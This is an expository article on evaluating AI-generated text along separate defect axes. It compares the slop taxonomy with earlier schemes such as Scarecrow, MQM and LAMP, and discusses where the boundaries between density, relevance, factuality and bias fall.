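# Dividing the quality of machine-generated text into separate axes of defect

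## What it means to split text quality into axes

Multidimensional evaluation of text means judging a piece of writing on several separate axes instead of giving it one overall score. An axis is a quality, such as accuracy or ease of following, on which a text can be better or worse and which a reader can judge apart from the others. The practice has spread with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their prose is nearly always grammatical but often disappoints, and a single low score doesn't show why.

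Take two invented answers to the question of how to remove limescale from a kettle. One is accurate but padded:

> Removing limescale is an important part of looking after a kettle. Scale can build up over time, and many people find that dealing with it makes a real difference. Boiling equal parts of white vinegar and water will loosen it. With a little regular care, a kettle can stay in good condition for years.

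The other is informative but disordered:

> Rinse twice afterwards or the tea will taste of it. An hour is enough. Half white vinegar, half water, and boil that before the hour starts. Unplug it first if you scrub. Citric acid works too.

Everything in the padded answer is true, but only one of its four sentences helps the reader with the kettle. The disordered answer gives the mixture, the soaking time, a warning and an alternative in two thirds as many words, but the reader has to work out that "it" means vinegar and that the first step comes last. If a rater gives both answers 3 out of 5, the scores don't show that the answers need different edits. The padded answer needs cutting, while the disordered one needs its facts reordered, and cutting it would only lose facts. Asking more raters would make the score more stable, but it still wouldn't show the reason for it.

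### The basic terms

A defect is a specific fault that counts against a text on one axis. For example, the remark that descaling is an important part of looking after a kettle is a defect of density, which is the amount of substantive content relative to length. An annotator is a person who reads texts and marks their defects. The annotator marks a stretch of words, called a span, and gives it a code, which is a label from an agreed list. In the padded answer, the span would be the whole opening sentence and the code would be Density. Unlike a score, an annotation records where the fault is and what kind it is.

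A construct is a quality that, unlike word count, nobody can observe directly and a reader has to infer from signs. Coherence, meaning how well sentences and paragraphs connect into an account the reader can follow, is a construct. One sign that the disordered answer lacks coherence is a pronoun that refers to the vinegar two sentences before the vinegar is mentioned.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats, as when two annotators working separately mark the same sentence. Validity is the degree to which it measures what its users think it measures. Word count is perfectly reliable but has poor validity as a measure of padding, since a long answer may contain many facts. The distinction matters just as much for an LLM judge, a language model that researchers prompt to rate or mark up text. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, for example, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025)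 gave OpenAI's GPT-5 their human annotators' guide and had it extract the defective spans. Such a judge could return identical marks on every run and still mark the wrong things.

A list of axes is a claim that evidence can support or undermine. The kettle answers show only that low density and poor coherence can occur separately in texts written for that purpose. If padded passages in real texts were nearly always hard to follow as well, or if annotators who disliked a text gave it low scores on every axis, a second score would add little to the first. To justify keeping two axes separate, researchers need texts that do well on one and badly on the other, and readers who record the difference.

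### Earlier ways of scoring quality

One family of automatic methods compares a text with a reference, a version that a person wrote in advance. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, is based on the share of a translation's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, its usual counterpart for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the summary.

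*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) compares two translations of a French sentence about fruit. The reference translation has "my most loved fruit". One candidate changes a single word of the reference and wrongly says "my most expensive fruit", while another correctly says "my favorite fruit". The wrong translation shares 13 of its 14 words with the reference, while the correct one shares 9 of its 11. Counting pairs of neighboring words widens the gap, to 11 of 13 against 6 of 10. An overlap score thus hides the difference between a harmless synonym and a factual error. It also requires a reference, even though a question can have many good answers. Several studies found that BLEU, an overlap score, tracked human judgment poorly, but Sai and colleagues explain that developers kept using it because they had no feasible alternative. Human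 ratings need skilled annotators and can take days, and developers want a score after every small change.

Human judges of translation have often given two ratings, one for adequacy (how much of the source's meaning survives) and one for fluency (how naturally the result reads). These two axes suit translation because the source text determines what the output should contain. They suit open questions less well. The padded kettle answer reads smoothly and includes the remedy, so it would score well on both, even though three of its sentences contribute nothing. Judges who rate one sentence at a time also cannot record that the sentences are in the wrong order.

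Preference voting came with chatbots. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, and sites such as Chatbot Arena rank models from large numbers of these votes, with the models' names hidden. Voting is quick and needs no reference text, but it doesn't record why the voter chose an answer. A vote between the two kettle answers might show little more than whether the voter was in a hurry. For *SlopBench*, a comparison of 18 language models, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) ran a voting site where visitors picked the sloppier of two texts. The site's older votes don't include a record of exactly which texts the visitor saw, so nobody can trace them to a feature of the writing.

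Pooling votes can also hide disagreement between voters. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of 115 arena voters by Garbacea, Wang and Tan, in which individual voters' rankings of the models had a mean correlation with the pooled ranking of 0.04 when calculated one way and 0.43 when calculated another.

### How "slop" led to lists of defects

"Slop" became a common name for bad AI-generated content around 2024, but its definitions gave researchers little to measure. The Oxford definition, as quoted by Shaib and colleagues, describes material made with a language model that people often view as "low-quality or inaccurate" and as "unwanted or inferior". Merriam-Webster made slop its 2025 word of the year and, as Moresapien's *AI Slop* paraphrases it, also defined the term by low quality. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped popularize the term, uses it for AI-generated content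 that is "both unrequested and unreviewed".

An annotator can check whether a statement is inaccurate. "Low-quality" only restates the question, "unwanted" depends on who receives the text, and "unreviewed" concerns what happened before anyone sent it. None of these gives the annotator a sentence to underline. Shaib and colleagues therefore treated slop as a construct and looked for observable faults that might add up to it, starting from what 19 experienced writers, researchers and other professionals listed when asked what makes a text slop. The result, the slop taxonomy, has seven codes in three groups:

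| Group | Codes |
|---|---|
| Information utility | Density, Relevance |
| Information quality | Factuality, Bias |
| Style quality | Structure, Coherence, Tone |

With this list, an annotator could code the padded kettle answer as Density and the disordered one as Coherence, so the annotations would distinguish the two.

A list of this kind captures only part of what people mean by "slop." Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, amplified, contested*, analyzed 516 Reddit posts and comments and found that users complained both of built-in defects and of platforms that push the material at them. They describe slop as partly a gap between what automated systems produce in bulk and what an audience expects. Annotating sentences cannot measure how often a feed repeats the same material.

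### Defects and signs of AI authorship

The word also conflates how good a text is with who or what wrote it. Authorship is a fact about the text's history, so a machine-generated text is still machine-generated after an editor deletes a padded sentence.

Shaib and colleagues adopt the Oxford definition, which refers to language models, but they note that human writing can read as slop and that much AI writing does not. Some of their texts came from Russell and colleagues (2025), whose study of how well people recognize AI text, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paired human news articles with machine-written ones. Annotators looking for slop marked spans in the human articles too. They called about a third of all the texts slop, although models had written all of the question-answering passages and many of the news articles. Readers can even prefer AI writing. *Is This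 Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a study in which readers identified the authorship of poems with only 46.6 percent accuracy and rated the AI poems above the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

The clues used to detect AI text are only loosely related to defects. *READER* (2026), a paper on detection, includes a prompt that lists cues for AI and human authorship. The AI cues include generic claims and the same point restated in synonyms, which are faults by most standards, but also a consistently polite tone, which in many settings is not a fault. The human cues include digressions and abrupt transitions. By these cues, the padded kettle answer would seem machine-written and the disordered one human-written, though both are defective. In *TURING* (2026), a study of how well people identify AI text, however, annotators tended to associate a lack of coherence with AI.

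Whether a sign of AI writing is a fault depends on the setting. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared 74 surveys of students in Vermont with 11,882 occasions on which Wikipedia editors had tagged a page as AI-generated. The students took neutrality and a lack of opinion as signs of AI, while the editors looked for enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Each group objected to writing that broke its own conventions, so a flat, impartial paragraph could seem suspicious in a chat between friends but be right for an encyclopedia. Some students cited errors as evidence of AI and others cited the absence of errors, though an absence of errors is hard to count as a defect in any setting.

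Software detectors do not help measure quality either. Roongta and colleagues sent 18 texts from six models to Pangram, a commercial detector, including writing from both ends of the range on their own slop measure. Pangram rated all 18 as 100 percent AI-generated. The sample is small, but there is no particular reason to expect a tool built to classify authorship to score good and bad machine prose differently.

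Readers' accusations of AI use might seem a better source, since accusers are at least reacting to something. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, studied 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to assess a sample of 7,500 accusations, and coded 300 confirmed accusations by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking or gatekeeping. The share of accusations with an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" came to account for 94 percent of the insults. As a control, the study tracked older words for fakery, such as "shill" and "astroturf", and their use did not rise in the same way.

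Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that had drawn an accusation with matched comments that had not. Features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human texts readers accused. They conclude that the accusations increasingly work as social gatekeeping, policing who counts as authentic, rather than as a screen for AI. That conclusion seems plausible but goes somewhat beyond what the comparison shows. An accuser may be responding to a real defect, such as a comment that makes no point, that features chosen to tell machines from people would not measure. Either way, researchers cannot treat comments that readers have called slop as a sample of machine writing, and they would have to annotate them before using them as a sample of bad writing.

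Book reviews show a similar pattern. Dibia collected 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestsellers, and an LLM judge flagged 38 as expressing suspicion that AI wrote the book. Two of the 38 were about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so those reviewers were criticizing the writing rather than detecting AI. Complaints about shallow content were also much more common in the flagged reviews than in the other critical reviews. A few reviewers had stronger evidence for the accusation, such as one who believed the author did not exist.

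Platforms may now be collecting such judgments in bulk. According to 404 Media's *AI Slop* coverage, LinkedIn has introduced a button labeled "Seems Like AI Slop". A user who presses it might mean that the post is empty, that a machine wrote it, or both.

### Who needs separate axes

People who choose between models need to know how each one fails. Roongta and colleagues score four surface habits, which are running over the requested length, opening repeated answers with the same words, writing paragraphs of uniform size and using stock phrases. Under their own weights, the models MiniMax M3 and Muse Spark 1.1 receive the same total, 23.1, where lower is better. MiniMax M3 does worse on length (15.7 against 9.4) and stock phrases (41.5 against 27.5), while Muse Spark 1.1 does worse on repeated openings (39.9 against 28.1) and uniform paragraphs (18.0 against 6.5). A buyer who wants short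 replies therefore has reason to choose Muse Spark 1.1, and one who wants varied openings across hundreds of messages has reason to choose MiniMax M3, but the total doesn't show this difference.

Model developers face a related problem. They often train against a reward model, a second model that scores each answer, and training favors whatever raises that score. If padding raises it, the model learns to pad, and a developer watching only the total sees an improvement. Separate scores for density and coherence would at least show whether one rose while the other fell. Shaib and colleagues hope their taxonomy can guide better reward models.

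The largest group is probably people who edit model output. Shaib and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which writing tasks made up 28.1 percent of ChatGPT use. Someone revising a draft needs both the span and the code, because each kind of defect calls for different work. A sentence marked for Density may only need cutting, one marked for Coherence may belong earlier in the draft, and one marked for Factuality can't be fixed until someone checks the claim.

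## Drawing up the list of axes

An annotator can report a fault only if the list has a code for it. Suppose an answer about limescale leaves out the warning to unplug the kettle. The slop taxonomy has no code specifically for omissions, and a missing sentence leaves no span to mark, so the annotation may not show the fault. It therefore matters how the list was made. Researchers have made lists by counting the criteria in published papers, collecting errors that readers marked, surveying experts, classifying the changes that professional writers make to AI drafts, or reading ordinary users' complaints.

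### Counting what researchers already rate

Existing research is the obvious place to look for a list. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed natural language generation (NLG), the field that studies programs that produce text. The survey collected 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three language models read every paper and extracted its evaluation criteria, and a fourth checked the results. The survey then kept only papers on the 30 most common tasks that produce open-ended prose, such as dialogue, translation and summarization, which left 3,334.

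The extraction produced 7,418 differently written names for criteria. A language model sorted these into QCET, an existing tree of 111 quality criteria, to which the researchers added six more, including engagingness and creativity. The most common criterion in human evaluations was fluency (806 papers), followed by relevance to the input (805), factual truth (778), correctness (694) and coherence (630). Informativeness, the nearest common criterion to density, was ninth (391). Much the same names appear in widely reused datasets such as SummEval, whose raters scored news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

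Researchers who used LLM judges had different priorities, with correctness first, the absence of toxic content sixth, and fluency outside the top ten. This matters for any list based on current practice, because 46 percent of the 2025 papers used LLM judges, up from less than 1 percent before 2023, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent. LLM judges are also less reliable on some axes than on others. In 70 papers that the team read by hand, the judges' scores for fluency and coherence had median correlations with human ratings of about 0.4 or less, while their scores for overall quality correlated more strongly.

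A count like this reflects researchers' habits as well as their needs. Yang and colleagues found that researchers tend to pair the most common metrics with the most common criteria, whatever the task, and often name no criterion. Two annotators checked 50 papers by hand and agreed on a stated quality for only 21 percent of 183 mentions of automatic metrics.

Two papers that use the same name for a criterion may also be rating different qualities. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft et al., 2020) examined 165 papers and found more than 200 terms for the qualities that people had rated. Some of the terms were synonyms, and some had several meanings. "Fluency", for example, might mean correct grammar in one paper and ease of reading in another. The newer count has the same problem, because the sorting model was given only the name of each criterion, not its definition.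 Two annotators checked 155 of the model's matches and gave them average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5, but a name can fit its place in the tree and still have meant something else in the original paper.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form by Shimorina and Belz on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, helps to pin such names down. It has three questions about each criterion:

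- What type of quality is it? The options are correctness, goodness, or a feature such as formality, which is neither good nor bad in itself.
- Which aspect of the output does it concern: form, content or both?
- What does the rater judge the output against? This may be nothing beyond the output itself, the input, or an outside standard.

Someone comparing two papers that both report "accuracy" could then see that one team checked summaries against their source articles and the other checked them against real-world facts.

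QCET has the same three divisions, with one extra option for comparison with a target text, so its branches show where the common criteria fall. Factual truth is correctness of content, judged against an outside standard. Relevance to the input is goodness of content, judged against the input. Coherence and informativeness, the common criterion closest to density, share a branch because both are goodness of content judged on the output alone. The three divisions therefore separate factuality from relevance but give no reason to separate coherence from informativeness. QCET lists those two as distinct criteria, but only their definitions distinguish them.

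### Collecting errors that readers mark

Counting criteria finds only faults that someone has already named. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) started from the texts instead to build their scheme, Scarecrow. It dates from the time of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They drafted some error types from linguistic analysis and from mistakes they had noticed in model output, then revised them over several pilot rounds in which 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. They wanted types that ordinary people could apply after an hour or two of training.

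The final list has ten axes. Five concern language: grammar and usage, off-prompt, redundant, self-contradiction and incoherent. Three concern facts: bad math, "encyclopedic" errors (such as naming the wrong prime minister) and violations of common sense. The researchers call the last two, "needs Google" and technical jargon, reader issues. These mark passages that may be perfectly good but that the reader can't check or follow without help.

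In the main study, crowd workers read a one-sentence, human-written prompt and a paragraph that continued it, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the paragraph. For each problem they found, they marked the smallest span that contained it, gave the span exactly one error type and a severity from 1 to 3, and explained the problem in their own words. If a passage had two problems, they marked it twice. The study collected about 13,000 annotations, ten for each of 1,300 paragraphs, with more than 41,000 marked spans in total.

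The error types affect one another's counts in two ways. "Incoherent" is defined as "confusing, but not any error type above", so it covers only the confusing text that the other language types don't. A reader who learns to recognize a new kind of error will therefore mark less of the same paragraph as incoherent. One fault can also hide another. GPT-2 Small, an older and much weaker model, wrote text so confused that it had little chance to contradict itself, and larger models contradicted themselves more often. The self-contradiction scores alone would make the weaker model look more consistent.

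Scarecrow's list also reflects its period, when models made more serious errors than a bland tone, such as "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau". None of its ten types covers tone in general, a missing point of view or paragraphs built on the same template. The paragraphs were only 80 to 145 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which left little room for a template to repeat.

Translators have a more elaborate scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It sorts translation errors into a few broad categories that divide into finer types, so a project can record as much detail as it needs. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) used a version with categories for accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale conventions such as date formats. Accuracy divides into mistranslation, omission, addition and untranslated text, while fluency includes grammar,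 spelling and register. Professional translators saw the source and the translation in the context of the whole document. They marked up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and graded each error's severity.

Unlike Scarecrow's crowd workers, these annotators could check every phrase against a source, so MQM can have a category for omissions. MQM has no real use for a density category, also because it depends on a source: a faithful translation of a padded paragraph is itself padded, and that isn't the translator's error. A list that works well for translation therefore can't simply be reused for a chatbot's answers.

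### Asking experts to define slop

Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people to define "slop" in their own words and then list the characteristics of a text that go with it. Six of the respondents worked in natural language processing, five in writing and three in machine learning, and the rest were two engineers, two linguists and a philosopher. Fourteen used language models more than twice a week, but only 11 had come across the word "slop" in connection with AI. The other eight presumably relied on the word's ordinary meaning and their own experience of chatbots.

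The researchers picked out key terms from the answers and added codes until further answers yielded no new ones. This gave them fifteen: factuality, information density, bias, relevance, repetition, templatedness (reliance on stock patterns), verbosity, word complexity, tone, coherence, fluency, diversity, engagement, vagueness and utility. All four authors then reviewed the codes and merged those that seemed redundant. Vagueness, for example, became part of information density. Diversity, engagement and utility also disappeared as separate codes, although the annotators' guide retains parts of them. Its entry on repetition includes low diversity of vocabulary, and its entry on bias includes text that seems detached when the reader expects engagement.

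Eleven codes remained. Relevance was the most common, appearing in 9 of the 19 responses. Factuality and repetition each appeared in 7, coherence in 6, density and verbosity in 5 each, fluency in 4, and tone in 3. Bias and templatedness each appeared in 2, and word complexity in 1.

Five professional copy-editors then tried the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries, and met to compare notes. They disagreed mostly about terminology and how many codes to apply, rather than about which passages were bad. For example, they had to settle whether fluency meant correct grammar or natural-sounding language. The final list has seven axes. Structure combines repetition and templatedness, Tone combines the original tone code with fluency, verbosity and word complexity, and the other five codes stand alone.

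The researchers used their own judgment both for this merging and for the taxonomy's three groups. They didn't test statistically which codes belong together, for example by asking readers to rate many texts on many adjectives and grouping the ratings that rise and fall together. Verbosity shows how much depends on that judgment. The guide defines it as excessive wordiness relative to the information conveyed, which is nearly the definition of low density. Yet they put verbosity under Tone, a style code, and density under information utility. Shaib and colleagues even write "verbosity (Density)" when describing what one annotator cared about. If they had grouped verbosity with density, some of the defects they counted as bad style would have counted as low information.

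The survey counts also need some caution. They total 51, fewer than three codes per response, so they mostly record which faults came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention bias might well have objected to it in a real text. Bias still became one of the seven axes with only two responses mentioning it, while verbosity, with five, did not. That is defensible, since a rare fault can be serious, but it means the number of mentions did not determine the list.

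The survey is also not fully independent of the research literature. Nine of the 19 respondents worked in language processing or machine learning, where fluency, coherence and relevance are standard terms, and the researchers were looking for concepts they could measure. It's not surprising, then, that many of the survey's codes resemble the most common criteria in Yang and colleagues' count, and the resemblance shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

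### Classifying professional edits

Editors can often improve a sentence without having a name for what was wrong with it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, therefore based a list on what professional writers changed. The team took paragraphs of published fiction and nonfiction, turned each into a writing instruction, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B carry out the instructions. From a preliminary study with professional writers they derived seven categories of edit:

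- cliché
- unnecessary or redundant exposition
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specificity and detail
- awkward word choice and phrasing
- tense inconsistency

Eighteen writers then used the categories to make 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, or between seven and eight per paragraph. The resulting collection is called LAMP. None of the three models wrote better than the others overall, which suggests that the categories aren't specific to one company's model, though all three date from 2024.

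In one of their examples, a scene in a Japanese restaurant, the model had written that "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The writer replaced this with "we have our father-daughter dinner" and added that the pair had been coming for two years, since the narrator's mother died. The edit shows that the writer thought the scene lacked a reason for these two people to be there. A reader marking errors might only have labeled the original clause a cliché. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, also trains a reward model on such edits. In one of its examples, a similar revision of a paragraph about a rainstorm raised the paragraph's quality score from 3.3 to 7.0.

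This method can miss some kinds of defect. LAMP's categories don't include factual error, and such a category would catch little in fiction, where writers are free to invent people and events. An editor of a news article would have to check whether they were real. The professional writers also worked on single paragraphs, so they had no occasion to move a paragraph or cut a section that strayed from the question. Clichés may bother them far more than they bother someone who wants to know how to descale a kettle.

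### Reading what users complain about

Li and Banks looked for the views of people with no professional stake in prose. They collected 516 Reddit posts and comments from six forums, all containing the phrase "AI slop" or a variant of it. The first author coded the material without a fixed list of codes, the second reviewed the results, and together they settled on four themes. An item could have more than one code. The largest theme, "constitutional defects", covers faults in the content itself and applied to 305 items. Complaints about platforms' algorithms applied to 110, ways of resisting slop to 103, and enjoyment or nostalgia to 80.

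Within the first theme, the most common complaint was visual degradation (108 items), such as merged bodies or an exit sign that reads "expror". Moral transgression followed with 92, many of them about videos of suffering animals. Narrative inconsistency had 63 and factual distortion 39. Another 35 items were complaints about the content's machine origin rather than anything visible in it.

These numbers aren't a basis for ranking the faults of prose, because the forums mostly discuss images and video, and Li and Banks offer their working definition only for visual slop. But two of the complaints have counterparts in text. A plot in which a character instantly acquires money has roughly the same flaw as an argument with a missing step, and invented news is false in any medium. The study also found that people sometimes like slop, which a survey about its faults is unlikely to reveal. Enjoyment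 alone accounted for 68 items, including the comment "This is the AI slop that I want" about some cat videos.

### Where the lists agree

Set against the seven axes of the slop taxonomy, the other lists have different gaps:

| Axis | Criteria in NLG papers | Scarecrow | MQM | LAMP | Reddit complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Informativeness | Redundant (partly) | — | Redundant exposition | — |
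| Relevance | Relevance to input | Off-prompt | Addition (partly) | Lack of specificity | — |
| Factuality | Factual truth, correctness | Bad math, encyclopedic, common sense | Mistranslation (against the source) | — | Factual distortion |
| Bias | Absence of bias or stereotypes | — | — | — | Moral transgression (partly) |
| Structure | Nonredundancy (rare) | Redundant (partly) | — | Redundant exposition | — |
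| Coherence | Coherence, internal consistency | Incoherent, self-contradiction | Inconsistency (partly) | Poor sentence structure | Narrative inconsistency |
| Tone | Fluency, empathy | Grammar and usage, technical jargon | Register, awkward style | Cliché, awkward wording, tense inconsistency, purple prose | — |
| No clear place | Omissions, toxicity, creativity | Needs Google | Omission, untranslated text, date formats | — | Visual degradation, machine origin, flooded feeds |

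The matches for LAMP come from Shaib and colleagues, who converted its categories into their own codes to get extra training data for a model that marks slop. They left out purple prose, which fits best under Tone. The other matches are approximate.

Some of the conversions are debatable. Shaib and colleagues file "lack of specificity and detail" under Relevance, but the clause about clinking chopsticks is relevant to a restaurant scene. The problem is that it would suit any restaurant, and their own guide lists such generic statements under density. They also merged vagueness into density when they coded the survey. The same complaint therefore counts as low density when an expert makes it and as irrelevance when an editor does. A model trained on both sources would get contradictory examples of the boundary between the two axes.

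Redundant exposition was coded as both Density and Repetition, one of which concerns information and the other style. The double label seems reasonable, because a sentence that repeats an earlier point both wastes space and sounds repetitive. But one edit can then remove a defect of each kind, and if most edits did this, separate scores for information and style would often change together. Tense inconsistency was coded as Tone, but it could as easily be a fault of coherence when a change of tense leaves the reader unsure what happened first.

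The lists can also conflict over whether something is a fault. Scarecrow's example of "needs Google" is a named artist in a named town, a detail that a reader would have to look up. LAMP's editors add such details to improve a paragraph. In Scarecrow's data, human writing had more reader issues than any model's output, probably in part because journalists include more checkable details. Training a model to minimize all ten Scarecrow types might therefore produce the vagueness that LAMP's editors removed.

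Coherence has a counterpart in all five of the other lists, and Factuality has one in four. Structure and Bias have the weakest support. Even the shared name "Bias" is misleading, because the NLG criterion mostly concerns unfairness and stereotypes, while the slop respondents who raised bias mainly complained that the text had no point of view.

The agreement on coherence is weaker than it appears. In Scarecrow the term covers confusion that fits no other category, in the LAMP conversion it covers badly built sentences, and on Reddit it concerns plots. These may be three qualities with one name, as Howcroft and colleagues found with other terms. Even if everyone meant the same thing, their agreement would show only that people care about coherence, not that they can judge it separately from density.

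### The objection from social context

All these methods assume that at least part of what makes a text bad is in the text. In *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, So and Long (2026) argue instead that the value or harm of AI content comes from its social context (who makes it, who engages with it and why), not from innate properties. They mainly criticize software that filters out synthetic content as if it were pollution, but their argument applies equally to a list of defects. They use "slop" to mean a social condition in which AI content is so plentiful and superficially competent that the signs people once used to judge quality no longer work. For example, smooth prose no longer suggests that somebody took trouble over it.

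Both of them also contributed to an earlier article, *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), which argues that slop has a social function. People collectively want more content than humans can supply, and AI fills some of the gap. On this view, a formulaic story about a reader's own dog might score badly on Structure and still be what the reader wanted.

So and Long's article is conceptual and reports no new data. They propose interviews with people who run content farms and a study of how LinkedIn members use the site's slop button, and they specify how each of their predictions could fail. Existing work offers some support for these predictions. One of Shaib and colleagues' respondents wouldn't call a first draft slop and objected instead to the "brazen publishing" of text that wastes a reader's time. Another thought sloppy notes could be a useful stage in an author's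 process. No code on the final list can record that difference, since the draft and the published page may be identical word for word. The survey form asked which characteristics "in text" go with slop, which steered people away from such answers.

Shaib and colleagues could reply that their annotators do consider context. They are instructed to weigh the context, purpose and intended audience of each text, and several of the guide's definitions depend on this. For example, a paragraph on the health benefits of running is irrelevant only because the reader asked how to improve a marathon time, and a formal tone is a fault in the guide's example because the text is a personal travel blog.

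This answers part of the objection. An annotator can take account of a purpose that is known or easy to guess, and some axes require little else. The objection applies more to judgments of density and relevance than to judgments of factuality. For example, whether an answer should first explain what limescale is depends a good deal on the reader, while the fact that vinegar dissolves it does not. A copy-editor working on a single article also has to imagine its audience.

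## Defining the seven axes and their boundaries

Shaib and colleagues' annotation guide has eleven entries for its seven codes, because Structure has two sub-codes and Tone has four. Each entry briefly describes a fault, gives a bad sentence as an example and explains why it counts as slop. Annotators can put several codes on the same span, so the definitions can overlap, and often do. This doesn't matter to an editor who only wants to know what to fix, but it is a problem when someone counts the codes, because a fault that fits two definitions can worsen two scores.

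Papers use names such as "fluency" in several senses, so each code needs a definition that distinguishes it from its neighbors. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, therefore keep the names of other criteria out of each definition. The slop guide's entry for Density breaks this rule by beginning with text that is "verbose", although Verbosity is a sub-code of Tone.

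Under this rule, better fluency means "more fluent output". That definition doesn't overlap with other criteria, but it gives annotators nothing to look for, so QCET needs to add notes and sample questions. A definition can also state what the criterion excludes. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) defines grammaticality as freedom from lexical and syntax errors "regardless of its content and meaning". The slop guide has few clauses of that kind, so annotators have to work out most exclusions themselves.

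A simple check for each axis could help them choose. These suggested checks are reasoned from the definitions, not taken from the guide or from any experiment, and each fails in some cases.

### Relevance

A passage lacks relevance if it misses the nuances of the query or task, contributes nothing to it, or seems disconnected from the text's purpose. For texts that don't answer a query, such as news articles, the guide tells annotators to consider "internal relevance", which is presumably whether the passage belongs with the rest of the article. An informative passage can still be irrelevant. For example, all three annotators marked as irrelevant a passage full of information on how Roman physicians repaired the faces of injured gladiators.

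People are most likely to confuse Relevance with Density, because filler also contributes nothing to the task. The suggested test is whether the passage would help answer a different question. The passage about gladiators would help a reader who asked how facial surgery began, so it belongs under Relevance. "Many factors can affect the result" wouldn't help answer any question, which makes it a Density defect. Relevance also excludes factual errors. Advice to descale a kettle with milk addresses the question but is wrong, so it belongs under Factuality.

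The check fails when there is no question to change. An annotator then has to guess the article's purpose, and two annotators may guess differently. The check also gives no clear result for answers that are on topic but vague. If someone wants to run a faster marathon and the answer is "Train harder", an annotator following the guide could label the defect Relevance, because the advice misses the nuances of the question, or Density, because it would fit almost any sport. Belz and colleagues have a separate criterion, specificity relative to the input, for whether an answer is too vague for the question. They also define relevance only "in a given sense", which leaves researchers to specify the sense they mean.

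### Density

The guide describes low density as wordy text with little information, including filler and generic statements that could appear almost anywhere. Length alone isn't a defect on this axis. The guide's example is a 33-word statement that it has become important to consider the factors behind a complex issue, which is never named.

The definition of Verbosity is almost the same as that of Density, but the guide's examples suggest a workable boundary. The Verbosity example is a 36-word sentence about a beverage and a skilled barista, which could be "I enjoyed the coffee". An editor would shorten that sentence but delete the Density example about the complex issue. Density could therefore apply to passages an editor would cut and Verbosity to those an editor would shorten, though this boundary isn't in the guide.

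Wordiness was hard to place in an earlier taxonomy too. In the preliminary study for LAMP, Chakrabarty and colleagues had eight writers label about 1,600 edits in their own words, and sorted the 50 labels into categories. They put "fluff", "concision" and "slim down" under redundant exposition, but "too wordy" and "very verbose" under purple prose. They describe purple prose as ornate, which is a matter of tone, but also as conveying little information.

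The suggested check for Density is to delete the span and see what information the reader loses. Deleting the first sentence of the padded kettle answer loses nothing. Several kinds of sentence defeat the check:

- A linking sentence such as "There is one exception" contains little information, but without it the next sentence may seem to contradict the previous one.
- A repeated fact can go without loss, just like an empty sentence, so the check can't separate Density from Repetition.
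- The coffee sentence does contain a fact, so deleting it loses something even though most of its words are unnecessary.

Deletion can also be the wrong repair. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that edits for lack of specificity typically made the text longer, because the writers added the missing details. A vague sentence about a restaurant may need to be deleted, or it may need a named dish, and an editor can't tell which from the Density code.

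### Factuality

Factuality covers incorrect or fabricated information and misleading or fallacious claims. The guide's example is a sentence saying that Dr. Sarah Johnson of Harvard University published groundbreaking research in 2022. The sentence is defective if she doesn't exist, works somewhere else or didn't publish the research. All three annotators also marked a real article that quoted Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton climate scientist, comparing climate change to "adding steroids to our weather". Oppenheimer exists and the comparison may be reasonable, but the quotation wasn't his.

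Annotators check this by consulting a source, but they first need to know which source counts. Belz and colleagues separate truth about the world from accuracy relative to a given source, but the slop guide's entry doesn't. The difference matters for the question-answering texts, because the models wrote them from web passages supplied with the query. An answer that correctly repeats an error from one of those passages is accurate relative to its source but false about the world.

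The check can take a lot of work and still leave doubts. Belz and colleagues cite a study by Thomson and Reiter in which people used web searches to check machine-written sports summaries and marked an average of 19 errors per summary. A game score is easy to look up, but it is harder to show that a quotation was invented, since failing to find it doesn't prove that nobody said it. A true statement can also mislead. "Most of our customers finish the marathon" may be correct, but it suggests that the product helped.

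Factuality excludes opinions, and it mostly excludes filler, because filler rarely contains a claim specific enough to be wrong. It is easiest to confuse with Bias. The guide calls the statement that the economic policy changes of 2023 were "universally beneficial" biased because it is one-sided, but the statement is also almost certainly false, since few policies benefit everyone. Factuality also overlaps with Coherence, because it covers fallacious claims and Coherence includes inconsistencies in an argument.

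### Bias

The guide's entry for Bias includes one-sidedness, under "inappropriate perspective or assumptions", but most of the entry is about text that has too little perspective and seems detached or too objective when the reader expects a point of view.

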